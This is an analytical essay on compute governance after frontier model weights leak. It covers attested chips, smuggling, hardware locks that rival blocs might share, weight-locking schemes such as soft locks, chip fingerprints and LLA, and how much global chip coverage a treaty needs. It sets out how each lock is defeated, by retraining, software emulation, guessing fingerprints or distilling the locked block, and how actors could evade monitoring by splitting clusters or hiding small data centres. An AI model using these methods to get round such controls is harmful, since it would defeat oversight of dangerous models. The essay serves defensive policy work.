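A smuggled chip could produce a genuine attestation, which would show the chip's identity and software but not who owned it or, without a separate location check, where it was. A key server that accepted every authentic H200 could therefore send the key to a smuggler's customer. To prevent this, the developer has to approve individual machines rather than all H200s. NVIDIA could also revoke the certificates of chips it knew to be missing. Neither measure would stop smuggled chips from running plaintext weights.

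Attackers can also practise on smuggled chips. They can open the chips, disturb their power supply and destroy as many as necessary, without an inspector or a cloud company noticing that any are missing. A flaw found this way may also exist in the developer's own chips of the same model.

Many of the buyers seem to be small. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. ChinaTalk questions how useful smuggled chips are in large clusters, since NVIDIA would not repair them. The lack of repairs is much less of an obstacle to running a leaked model. An order of 250 H200s could run about 2,000 agents, with each group of eight chips working separately.

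### Designs that rival blocs might accept

An agreement that applied to both sides would give China a reason to build chips that enforce the lock, because China could demand the same of American chips. Each side would then want proof that the other's chips complied with the agreement, and that its own contained no hidden means of foreign control. Aarne and Petrie expect countries to begin with an interim standard based on existing technology, then develop something they can trust more.

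Existing security modules would be the quickest to adopt, but they are often tied closely to one company's other products, and their designers usually had weaker attackers than a rival state in mind. Open-source designs avoid some of these problems, but a subtle weakness can survive public scrutiny. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards.

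Countries could instead design a new standard together and require engineers from each side to justify every choice. A weakness would be harder to hide if the engineer who proposed it had to explain why the design needed it. Aarne and Petrie think joint design may be especially necessary for the tamper-resistant enclosure, because physical defences are much harder to verify mathematically than software or the logic of a chip.

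If the two blocs cannot work together that closely, they could put duplicate security processors in every device. Each bloc would design and manufacture one processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. A secret instruction to let forbidden work through would fail unless both processors contained it. Other countries could trust the device too, unless they thought the blocs were colluding. The part that compares the outputs would need its own protection, perhaps two nested enclosures, one made by each bloc. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise security's share of a device's cost from, say, 5% to 10%.

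Duplication protects against a processor that permits too much, but it also lets either bloc shut down the other's chips by making its own processor disagree deliberately. China might regard an American processor inside every Ascend as the kind of foreign off switch it wants to avoid, and the United States could object to a Chinese processor for the same reason. The blocs would at least need to agree on a way to restart a device after a mismatch.

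Alternatively, China could make the enclosures for chips used in the United States, and the United States could make those for chips used in China. Each side would have strong reason to make its enclosures hard to open, because its rival would be the one trying to open them. Aarne and Petrie think the risk of backdoors would be manageable if the bloc that made an enclosure had no access to the chips inside it. They rule out the same arrangement for the security processor, because a deliberate flaw in its licensing system might let one bloc restrict the other's computing.

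Chinese factories should find it easier to make an enclosure or a small security processor than a competitive accelerator. HBM currently limits Huawei's production, and neither part would need much of it. Letting rivals watch the work may be harder. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of each bloc stay on site at the factories, that someone other than the manufacturer test every security processor, and that customers receive devices at random so that nobody can direct a compromised batch to a particular buyer. They would publish these procedures, since the states most likely to attack the system would know them anyway.

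Both sides would also have to register powerful chips that lacked the new hardware. For China, that would mean declaring the smuggled ones. Selling them is not illegal in China, but declaring them would show the United States which of its export controls had failed and possibly who had broken them. Their owners would have little reason to cooperate unless the agreement protected them from the consequences.

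## Can a model be made useless on other chips after its weights leak?

Encryption stops protecting a model once someone has a readable copy. A few research groups have tried altering the weights themselves so that a stolen copy gives bad answers or runs slowly on any chip the developer has not approved. Clifford and colleagues, whose 2024 comparison of accelerators is discussed above, tested several such methods. Such methods include soft locks, which make a model worse on unapproved chips, and hard locks, which stop it from working on them at all.

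They assume an attacker who has the locked model's weights and knows its architecture but has no approved chip. They do not try to defend against someone with physical access to one. They also say that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and access could get around them.

### Soft locking

A soft lock takes advantage of differences in what chips do well. Some can calculate in number formats that others lack, and some speed up models that have been pruned, meaning that many of their weights are set to zero. The developer fine-tunes the finished model to work in an approved setting and fail in another. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. Clifford and colleagues give the loss as

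L_lock = L(f_a(x), y) + λ(ε − L(f_u(x), y))²

Here x is an input, such as a photo, and y is the correct answer. The function f_a is the model in the authorized setting, and f_u is the same model in an unauthorized one, for example after its weights are rounded to 8 bits. L is an ordinary measure of error, such as cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability.

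The first term therefore rewards good answers in the authorized setting. The second is smallest when the error in the unauthorized setting equals a target, ε, so training pushes that error up to the target and no further. λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Clifford and colleagues used λ = 1 and ε = 5. Guessing evenly among ten categories gives a cross-entropy of ln 10, about 2.3, so with ten categories a target of 5 means answers worse than chance.

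They tried this on three image classifiers (ResNet18, ResNet50 and ViT-B) and on BERT, a small language model from 2018. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and task | Setting the lock blocks | Accuracy, authorized setting | Accuracy, blocked setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, photos in 10 categories | Half the weights pruned | 94% | 10% |
| ViT-B, photos of flowers | Half the weights pruned | 100% | 1% |
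| BERT, judging grammar | Half the weights pruned | 83% | 30% |
| BERT, recognizing paraphrases | 5% of the weights pruned | 84% | 69% |
| ResNet50, image classification | 8-bit integers, for a 16-bit model | 91% | 30% |
| ResNet50, image classification | 8-bit floating point, for an 8-bit integer model | 50% | 43% |

The lock in the last row failed because it lowered the model's accuracy by 39 percentage points in the authorized setting and left accuracy nearly the same in both formats. The precision locks that worked all blocked a move to fewer bits, so an older chip that handles 16-bit numbers could still run a locked 16-bit model at full accuracy.

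Such a lock would hurt a thief mainly by making it harder to shrink the model. At 16 bits, the trillion-parameter example would need four servers of eight A100s, instead of one at 4 bits. On a CPU server with 500 GB/s of memory bandwidth, its maximum speed would fall from 31 tokens a second to about 8. That would be a real obstacle for individuals and small groups, but Clifford and colleagues did not test the lock on any model close to this size. The developer would also have to give up 4-bit weights on its own chips.

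Running a soft-locked model takes no extra computation, and creating one takes about as much as fine-tuning. A chip without the right hardware can break the lock by imitating the authorized setting in software, which restores the accuracy with a moderate loss of speed. Clifford and colleagues measured this loss on an RTX A6000 workstation card with OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Imitating sparse hardware cut the speed at which the model read prompts from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens a second, and imitating 8-bit integer hardware cut it from 3,505 to 1,865, a little under half in both cases.

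An attacker with suitable data can also retrain the model. When the lock blocked 50% pruning, image classifiers regained most of their accuracy after about five passes through the training data, while installing the lock took 25. They did not fully recover at 5% and 25% pruning. Clifford and colleagues estimate that removing a lock can cost about as much as fine-tuning the model for its task, which for a frontier model would be a small fraction of its training cost. Adding random noise to the weights costs even less, and it restored much of the accuracy in some of their tests but almost none in others.

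### Hard locking with a chip's fingerprint

A hard lock scrambles the weights with a key derived from the approved chip itself. Clifford and colleagues propose three of these fingerprints:

- **Timing.** The number of clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly.
- **Rounding errors.** A hash, or short digest, of the tiny errors a GPU makes while computing several layers. These vary with the GPU model and the software version.
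- **Physical variation.** The pattern of ones and zeros in a chip's memory when it powers on, which depends on small manufacturing differences. Engineers call such a feature a physical unclonable function (PUF).

Three ways of scrambling the weights of a ResNet18 were tested. With the right fingerprint, the model was 95.4% accurate, the same as the original, and with a wrong one its accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance. Unscrambling took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of CPU time and happens only when the model loads.

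How hard the lock is to break depends on how many fingerprints are possible and how long each guess takes. With standard encryption, a guess is quick to check because a wrong key gives evenly spread numbers, while real weights cluster around zero. The other two methods, shuffling the weights and disguising their distribution before encrypting them, remove this clue, so the attacker has to run the model after each guess to see whether it works.

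A timing fingerprint has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. At the measured time per guess, trying them all on the small test model would take between 4 and 33 days of CPU time, or less than an hour on 1,000 processor cores. Guesses take longer with larger models, but the attacker may not need many, because GPUs of the same design give the same or similar values, and Clifford and colleagues published several of these values, including the A100's.

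The memory fingerprint has more than 256 bits, too many to guess, but reading it requires firmware support that is currently missing. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) surveys 37 fingerprints that software can read from existing devices. Those based on the start-up state of a chip's memory are available only at power-on. One GPU fingerprint can be read at any time, by overclocking the chip until it makes mistakes, but about 10% of its bits change between readings of the same chip. A decryption key has to be exactly right, so deriving one from this fingerprint would require error correction.

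Even a perfect fingerprint does not stop a thief from copying the weights out of the approved chip's memory. The chip unscrambles them there when the model loads, so the copy runs anywhere. Hard locking therefore protects the stored file, as encryption already does, but adds nothing once working weights have leaked.

### Putting the key into the computation

Another approach keeps the weights unusable without a secret key, even while an approved chip is running them. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) proposed one such scheme, the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*. The developer trains the network with the key, which is stored on approved chips, and each bit determines whether the chip reverses the sign of one neuron's value. Without the key, accuracy fell by 73% to 80%, but an attacker with some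 training data could recover much of the lost accuracy by retraining the model. *Deep-Lock* (2020), which proposes a rival scheme, cites retrained HPNN models with 82% accuracy on pictures of clothing and 79% on everyday photos.

HPNN does not work well on large language models, which can lose many neurons without much effect. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested HPNN on four models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters and found that most configurations barely reduced the models' performance. The paper's own scheme, also called LLA, instead locks a small number of unusually influential neurons.

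Each block of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which expands the numbers representing a token into thousands of intermediate values and then combines them again. LLA shuffles some of these values in one block. In simplified form, the block computes

Y = σ(XW₁) · R · K · W₂, where W₂ = KᵀRᵀW.

X is the input, Y is the output, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and W₁ and W are the block's original weights. K is the secret shuffle, which a small circuit on the approved chip carries out. W₂ contains the reverse shuffle, Kᵀ, which cancels K on an approved chip. On any other chip, the values reach W₂ in the wrong order. R is a rotation that spreads the influence of the most important values across all the shuffled ones, so an attacker cannot repair the model by putting just a few back in place.

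Without the key, all four models were unusable in every configuration. A 7,168-bit key added less than 0.1% to the arithmetic. Li and colleagues then attacked the lock by searching for the shuffle that best reproduced the answers of a working copy, which a real attacker might be able to query through the developer's public service. Their best attack returned at most 86% of the values to their places when LLA shuffled 256 of them, and at most 38% when it shuffled 8,192. Each attack was limited to two hours on a single workstation GPU, far less computing than a state or a large company could use.

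Li and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power could use distillation to replace the whole locked block. In the largest of the four models, the locked network has about 142 million parameters (4,096 × 11,520 × 3), less than 2% of the model. Training a replacement for it should take far less computing power than training a new model. Locking more blocks would make this attack harder, but they put the whole key in one block partly because that helps the lock resist other attacks.

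Of these methods, only LLA could still protect weights copied from an approved chip's memory. It would need a new circuit in every approved accelerator, and every unlocked copy of the original weights would have to stay secret. Similar ideas have a poor record so far. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a weakness shared by several published ways of scrambling weights. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) reports recovering most of a small fingerprint-locked network within minutes.

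### Number formats that older chips lack

Some models are awkward to run on other chips, though nobody intended it. Newer accelerators have circuits for FP8 and FP4, floating-point formats that use 8 and 4 bits per number. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), NVIDIA's B200 and AMD's MI355X support both. AMD's older MI300X supports FP8 but not FP4, and the A100 supports neither.

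A chip can use weights in a format it cannot multiply directly. It keeps them in memory at 4 or 8 bits and converts a few at a time to 16 bits just before using them. The serving program vLLM already runs FP8 models this way on the A100's generation of GPUs, according to *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026).

Weights in MXFP4, a common 4-bit format, can be converted to BF16, a 16-bit format, without loss. Each MXFP4 weight is a simple number, such as 1.5 or 6, multiplied by a power of two that it shares with 31 other weights. BF16 can represent the result exactly because it has a very wide range and the result has few significant binary digits. Kadvani and colleagues conclude that a BF16 copy of an MXFP4 model would be just as accurate.

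The speed penalty depends on how busy the chip is. With a single user, memory bandwidth limits speed, so smaller weights help even if the chip has to convert them. Kadvani and colleagues cite a test in which an A100 ran a 14-billion-parameter model 2.12 times as fast with 4-bit integer weights as with 16-bit weights. With many users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the gain nearly disappears. On an H100 serving 256 requests at once, 4-bit weights made a 12-billion-parameter model only 2% faster.

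Native low-precision arithmetic is most useful on busy servers, and even there an older chip may not lose much. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports that FP8 made an AMD accelerator 1.13 to 1.44 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic did when serving an 8-billion-parameter model. A similar chip without FP8 would therefore produce 12% to 31% fewer tokens in the same time. Conversion also takes time, but better software can reduce it. *Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference* (Qi, Jiang and Annavaram, 2026) reports doubling the speed of the conversion step for one 4-bit format, which made whole models up to 1.54 times as fast.

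A developer could choose an unusual number format. Clifford and colleagues point out that Tesla's Dojo chip has its own versions of 8-bit and 16-bit floating point, and that imitating another chip's circuits in software often takes orders of magnitude more energy. But once someone has worked out the format, a thief can convert the whole file to a standard one without imitating the original chip, because the model's answers only need to be good, not identical to the original's.

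### Software written for another chip

A model's operations run as chip-specific programs called kernels, and kernels written in NVIDIA's CUDA language do not run on other chips. For common models, developers have already done much of the conversion. *Beyond Porting*, from vLLM, describes AMD versions of vLLM's main routines, with the same high-level code working on three successive AMD chips. AMD also offers a tool that translates CUDA programs, and reports that it preserved up to 81% of the code in one signal-processing application. This is weak evidence about language models because it is the vendor's own example and comes from a different field.

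AI systems now do a growing share of this work. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes kernels for Meta's own accelerator. The system receives a description of each operation and three worked examples, then revises its code in response to error messages and test results. It produced working kernels for 481 of 568 operations (84.7%), which together passed more than 20,000 tests. The models that wrote the code were openly available, so a thief could use them too, though the system was designed to produce correct kernels rather than fast ones.

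*KernelEvolve* (2025), from another team at Meta, covers speed as well. An expert can take two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for a new platform by hand. The team's system reduced this to hours, and its versions of 160 operations were all correct on NVIDIA, AMD and Meta chips. Meta gave the system a library of information about Meta's own chips, which an outsider might not have.

*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested several AI systems on six hardware platforms, including three Chinese ones and two from unnamed makers. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, on 110 common operations. Speed is relative to each platform's existing version of the operation and covers only the kernels that worked.

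| Platform | Correct kernels | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 92% | 0.86 |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 |
| Unnamed platform A | 89% | 0.18 |
| Unnamed platform B | 96% | 0.89 |

On the other platforms, the system needed 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens as on NVIDIA and took up to twice as long, but even on the slowest platform it took only 18 hours in total. Some other AI systems did much worse on platforms other than NVIDIA. AutoKernel, for example, fell from 87% correct on NVIDIA to 25% on Iluvatar.

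Specialized operations are harder than common ones. On NVIDIA hardware, Claude Code got 68% of vLLM's specialized operations right, and on 13 of the 50 operations, all four combinations of AI system and model failed. The hardest included managing the memory used by long conversations, multiplying low-precision numbers and running mixture-of-experts layers, all of which matter for serving a large leaked model efficiently. But Zang and colleagues allowed only 30 minutes per operation, and more capable models have come out since. A thief could spend weeks on the few kernels that one model needs, or use slower, simpler versions.

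### What the obstacles are worth

None of these methods reliably stops someone with working weights from using other chips. Most raise the cost by a factor that a well-resourced attacker could afford. If a soft lock halved the speed of every outside chip, running a million agents on H100s would take about 64,000 GPUs instead of 32,000. At the recent rate, growth in the world's AI computing power would make up the difference in about nine months.

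The obstacles matter more to someone with one small machine and little expertise, at least at first. Halving the speed of a CPU server could make a slow model too slow to be useful, and a missing kernel could stop an amateur. But apart from the loss of speed, most of these obstacles have to be overcome only once per leak. Retrained weights, a replacement for a locked block and new kernels are all files, so the first person to produce them can post them online for everyone else.

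## How complete must chip coverage be?

Altering the weights does not reliably stop someone who has a working copy, so their main obstacle after a leak is finding enough chips that are neither monitored nor restricted by a refusal rule. The number of these chips that can safely stay in use depends on whether the aim is to stop anyone from running even one copy, prevent mass deployment, or keep a rival state from gaining a strategic advantage.

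### The coverage formula

Suppose the world has S H100e of usable AI compute, and stock coverage is c. The compute left outside is then (1 − c) × S. One actor can usually gather only part of it, whether by buying, renting, stealing or commandeering chips. Let h be that part, as a share of all outside compute, and let m be the least compute that defeats the aim. The aim is safe as long as

h × (1 − c) × S < m.

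Solving for c gives

required stock coverage = 1 − m ÷ (h × S).

If the answer is negative, the required coverage is zero, because nobody could gather enough compute even if the scheme covered no chips. For example, with S = 15 million, an actor able to gather 5% of outside compute could have at most 750,000 H100e, so an aim with m = 1 million would need no coverage.

In January 2026, Epoch AI put S at more than 15 million H100e. If one actor could gather every uncovered chip (h = 1), stopping anyone from running a copy on eight H100s would require coverage of 1 − 8 ÷ 15,000,000, or 99.99995%. The required coverage falls to 99.3% for m = 100,000 and 93.3% for m = 1 million. Lowering h to 0.1 has the same effect as multiplying m by ten, so m = 100,000 would then also require 93.3%.

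The stock has since grown to an estimated 40 to 50 million H100e. The table repeats the calculation for 45 million.

| Aim | m (H100e) | h | Compute that can stay outside (H100e) | Coverage needed, S = 15 million | Coverage needed, S = 45 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop anyone running one copy | 8 | 1 | 8 | 99.99995% | 99.99998% |
| Stop mass deployment | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 99.3% | 99.8% |
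| Stop mass deployment | 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 million | 93.3% | 97.8% |
| Stop a rival state gaining a strategic advantage | 1 million | 1 | 1 million | 93.3% | 97.8% |
| Stop a rival state gaining a strategic advantage | 1 million | 0.1 | 10 million | 33.3% | 77.8% |

The values of m are illustrative, because nobody knows how much compute mass misuse or a strategic advantage would take. Errors in S matter less. If the true stock were 22.5 million, half the estimate, the requirement for m = 100,000 and h = 1 would still be 99.6%. Some of the stock is also not running. You estimates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. Coverage should still include the chips in storage, because their owners can install them later.

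### What the three aims involve

To stop even a single copy, m = 8 is too high, because an eight-A100 server with enough memory for a trillion-parameter model counts as only 2.5 H100e. Epoch's total also leaves out Macs, gaming cards and CPU servers, so covering every chip in that total would still not achieve the aim.

Scher and Thiergart likewise consider control probably infeasible if a model can run on consumer hardware. A larger model would reduce the required coverage only slightly. If a leaked model could not run on fewer than 64 H100s, as many accelerators as Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, the world could safely leave just under 64 H100e uncovered. With a stock of 45 million H100e, that would still require 99.9999% coverage.

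The mass-deployment threshold of 100,000 H100e is about the size of OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2023, which Epoch AI estimates at 103,000. At the speeds measured for DeepSeek and Kimi models, that much compute could run roughly 800,000 to 3 million agents. The right threshold depends on the harm. A fraud operation might need only a thousand agents, which could run on roughly 30 to 130 H100s, and stopping it would be nearly as hard as stopping a single copy of the model.

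A leading developer had about a million H100e in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 386,000 to 1.7 million that year, and that a developer with a million could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. A state that had stolen the weights could skip the original training, so it might need less computing power.

Location matters most for this last aim. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. An agreement that covered every chip except those in China would therefore reach about 90% coverage. That would leave about 4.5 million H100e uncovered, and the Chinese government could reach a million by commandeering less than a quarter of that. An agreement that left out the United States would be a far larger problem for China.

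### Why h is hard to pin down

The formula treats h as a fixed number, but it probably rises with coverage. When nothing is covered, the outside compute belongs to thousands of owners, and even Google has only about a quarter of it. As more owners join, the chips left outside increasingly belong to owners who refused to join or hid their chips. Suppose an agreement reaches 97.8% coverage on the assumption that nobody can gather more than a tenth of the remaining million H100e. If one government owns all of it, it has ten times the 100,000 the agreement allowed for. At high coverage, it is safer to assume h is close to 1.

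The same assumption applies to harms that add up across many people. If a thief posts the weights online, ten thousand unconnected users might do as much total damage as one large service. Each user would have little compute, but together they could use all that is available.

Covered chips can also fail to enforce the refusal rule. If owners removed the rule from 1% of a fully covered stock of 45 million H100e, they would have 450,000 H100e for forbidden work, more than four times the amount that defeats the mass-deployment aim. A flaw in widely shared firmware could let them remove it from much more than 1%.

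### Shares and absolute numbers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American organization where Scher and Thiergart wrote their report, has also published a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large training runs, track new chips and find existing ones. They expect some readers to object that finding old chips is wasted effort because new production will soon dwarf them. They reply that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total.

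The formula supports them because the compute that can safely stay outside, m ÷ h, does not depend on S. If S doubles while m and h stay the same, the required percentage rises, but the permitted number of chips does not change.

A100s and A800s now provide less than 1% of the world's computing power, but those sold since 2022 still amount to about 320,000 H100e. If an agreement covered every other AI chip in the world, coverage would be 99.3%, but an actor who gathered all the uncovered chips would have three times as much compute as the mass-deployment aim allows. Some of those chips have probably failed, though two-thirds would have to be gone before the total fell to 100,000 H100e.

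New production can use up the allowance even faster. Chipmakers sold around 9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. If 1% of those went missing, about 90,000 H100e would be outside coverage.

A percentage is still useful for judging how much of the industry has to take part. Five companies own 71% of the world's compute, so their full cooperation would bring an agreement within about 7 percentage points of 77.8%, the lowest requirement in the table for the current stock, but leave it about 29 points short of 99.8%.

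### The 16-H100e limit

The draft treaty limits the size of each unmonitored cluster instead of the worldwide total of unmonitored chips. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100 equivalents must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them, or work together over a network.

Scher and colleagues chose this limit with training in mind. Running 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the point at which the treaty starts to monitor training runs, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the point at which it bans them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. The limit might later have to fall to 8 H100e, but Scher and colleagues expect even 16 to be hard to enforce.

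Sixteen H100s are plenty for running stolen weights, since they have slightly more memory than the eight H200s that served 64 agents in SemiAnalysis' tests. An actor who wanted 100,000 H100e could spread them over 6,250 clusters of the permitted size, each running its own copy of the model. The treaty forbids owners from splitting up a large cluster to avoid monitoring, and asks governments to make reasonable efforts to watch sales. But copies that work independently need hardly any connection between them, so enforcement would depend on noticing that the clusters had the same owner.

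The treaty also limits each unmonitored cluster to 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains why limiting only arithmetic speed is not enough. Fifty 80 GB A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory, so they can hold much larger models. An unmonitored cluster within the memory limit could not hold Kimi K3 in accelerator memory, because the model needs at least 1,400 GB at 4 bits. But main memory does not count towards the limit, so a CPU server with enough of it could still run the model slowly.

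Other proposals would exempt larger clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight sets of proposals, including one that would regulate clusters starting at 10¹⁷ operations a second and another starting at 10¹⁸, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A thousand H100s could run roughly 8,000 to 31,000 agents, so a threshold meant to catch dangerous training can still allow large-scale use of a stolen model.

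Scher and colleagues do not claim to solve this problem. They accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, and instead propose limiting further training of those models. They also argue for halting development before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, because controlling inference would take more invasive measures. The 16-H100e limit does not handle a leak of such a model.

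### Exempting consumer GPUs

Aarne and Petrie expect that an agreement based on flexHEG could exempt consumer GPUs, even though they say the best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre GPUs and may be better value. They add that large companies avoid gaming cards for legal and practical reasons.

Their case is mainly about scale. They doubt that there are enough consumer GPUs for one actor to stockpile a dangerous number, and expect intelligence agencies and inspectors to notice a state or large company that tried. Authorities could also ask distributors for proof that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers. Governments could make new cards less useful in clusters by putting a small tax on fast networking features, or by encouraging manufacturers to restrict what the cards can run, as makers of games consoles already do.

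The argument is fairly strong for mass deployment. Running a million agents on CPU servers with two gaming cards each would take about 500,000 servers and a million cards. Someone who linked enough cards to hold the whole model in the cards' memory would get more output from each card, but would still have to buy a very large number of them.

For a single copy, the exemption works only if the weights stay secret. Aarne and Petrie say that if small amounts of consumer computing proved dangerous, the world would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies, helped by AI.

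Exempt cards also use up part of the allowance for other chips. If an actor could secretly gather 20,000 H100e of gaming cards, an agreement with m = 100,000 could allow that actor less than 80,000 H100e of uncovered data-centre chips. If the cards alone were enough to reach m, covering more data-centre chips would not help. Aarne and Petrie propose a looser standard. They think a census of data-centre chips could reduce unaccounted compute to a level comparable with consumer chips and other marginal sources. That is a sensible place to stop if consumer chips are harmless in total, which the comparison does not establish.

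Scher and colleagues worry more about consumer hardware, warning that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

### Governing a moving frontier

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, so a fixed limit on cluster size weakens over time. Aarne and Petrie answer that the same advances usually improve the largest models too, so actors with more compute should stay ahead and can use their better models to build defences. On this view, an agreement needs to govern only the most advanced models of the day and can ignore older capabilities as they spread.

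In the formula, this means that m grows with S. Suppose a strategic advantage always takes one-fifteenth of the world's compute. That was 1 million H100e when S was 15 million, and it is 3 million now that S is about 45 million. With h = 1, the required coverage stays at 93.3% however large the stock becomes. In MIRI's argument, m is fixed or falling, so the required coverage keeps rising.

Which view is right depends on the harm. A military or economic advantage is relative, so a state with a million H100e is less of a threat to rivals with 40 million than to rivals with 4 million. But a larger fleet elsewhere does not make a biological weapon less deadly. Scher and colleagues suggest that biological weapons may be a case where attack takes few resources and defence is infeasibly hard. They expect that even where defenders could eventually win, there will be a period when attackers have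 capable AI and defenders have not finished protecting everything. Against such harms, a better model in a well-equipped laboratory helps only if it leads to a working defence in time.

A leak also removes part of the lead that Aarne and Petrie rely on, because the thief gets a frontier model without having the compute to train one. Better-equipped actors can still run more copies, and they will pull ahead again when they finish a better model. Aarne and Petrie's argument is therefore more persuasive for an old leaked model than for a new one.

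The frontier also has to keep moving. Under MIRI's treaty it would stop, and anyone who secretly improved the algorithms could catch up, so the treaty restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years of progress would cut the time 16 H100s need to match a present-day 10²⁴-operation model from two years to about 81 days. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same research's estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold reduction, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

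### How the requirement changes over time

The two trends compound when m measures the compute needed to train a dangerous model outside the scheme. The table starts from m = 100,000 and assumes that h = 1, S keeps growing 2.6-fold a year (the latest rate), and m falls threefold a year.

| Years from now | m (H100e) | S (H100e) | Required coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 45 million | 99.8% |
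| 1 | 33,000 | 117 million | 99.97% |
| 2 | 11,000 | 304 million | 99.996% |
| 3 | 3,700 | 791 million | 99.9995% |

The fall in m is the harder problem because it shrinks the permitted amount of outside compute, from 100,000 H100e to 3,700 in three years. Growth in S gives inspectors more chips to track but doesn't change that amount. Both trends could slow, and three years is a long time to extrapolate them.

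Better training methods do not shrink a model that has already leaked, so the memory needed for one copy stays about the same unless someone finds a way to compress it further. The compute needed for a million agents can still fall as software improves. New chips also run more agents per H100e. The growth rates Li found imply that the average H100e could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. An actor with only old A100s would not get that benefit, but one with smuggled new chips would.

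In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues pessimistically assume that algorithms may improve quickly and that developers can train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

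### Why large clusters are easier to find

Hidden chips count as outside compute, so the coverage an agreement can achieve depends partly on what investigators can find. At the rates in the table, m falls below 10,000 H100e after a little more than two years. Data centres smaller than roughly that are hard to detect, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. The main sign of a hidden data centre is its cooling.

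| Size of facility | Power | Typical cooling | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre container |

Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognize data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This was one small test, and intelligence agencies may do better.

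Electricity records have a similar limit. Unlike most buildings, a data centre draws steady power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for investigators to check individually. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of businesses use a similar amount of power. At the same power per chip, an eight-GPU server draws about 8 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car.

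Scher and colleagues give similar estimates. They consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and those of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

These estimates mostly concern owners who are not trying to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Ownership records offer a separate check. Of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count (apparently measured in H100e), researchers can trace 15.7 million to a particular company. Another 1.1 million belong to owners in China, and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. According to the paper, further work should trace much of this, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million is the whole allowance for the strategic-advantage aim with h = 1, and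 ten times the allowance for mass deployment.

Detection lowers h for large amounts of compute, because an actor can use only what it can gather without anyone noticing and stepping in. It does almost nothing to stop a single copy of a model, and it helps less against a stolen model than against a secret training run. An actor running a stolen model can split 100,000 H100e into 100 sites of 1,000, each too small to notice from the air.

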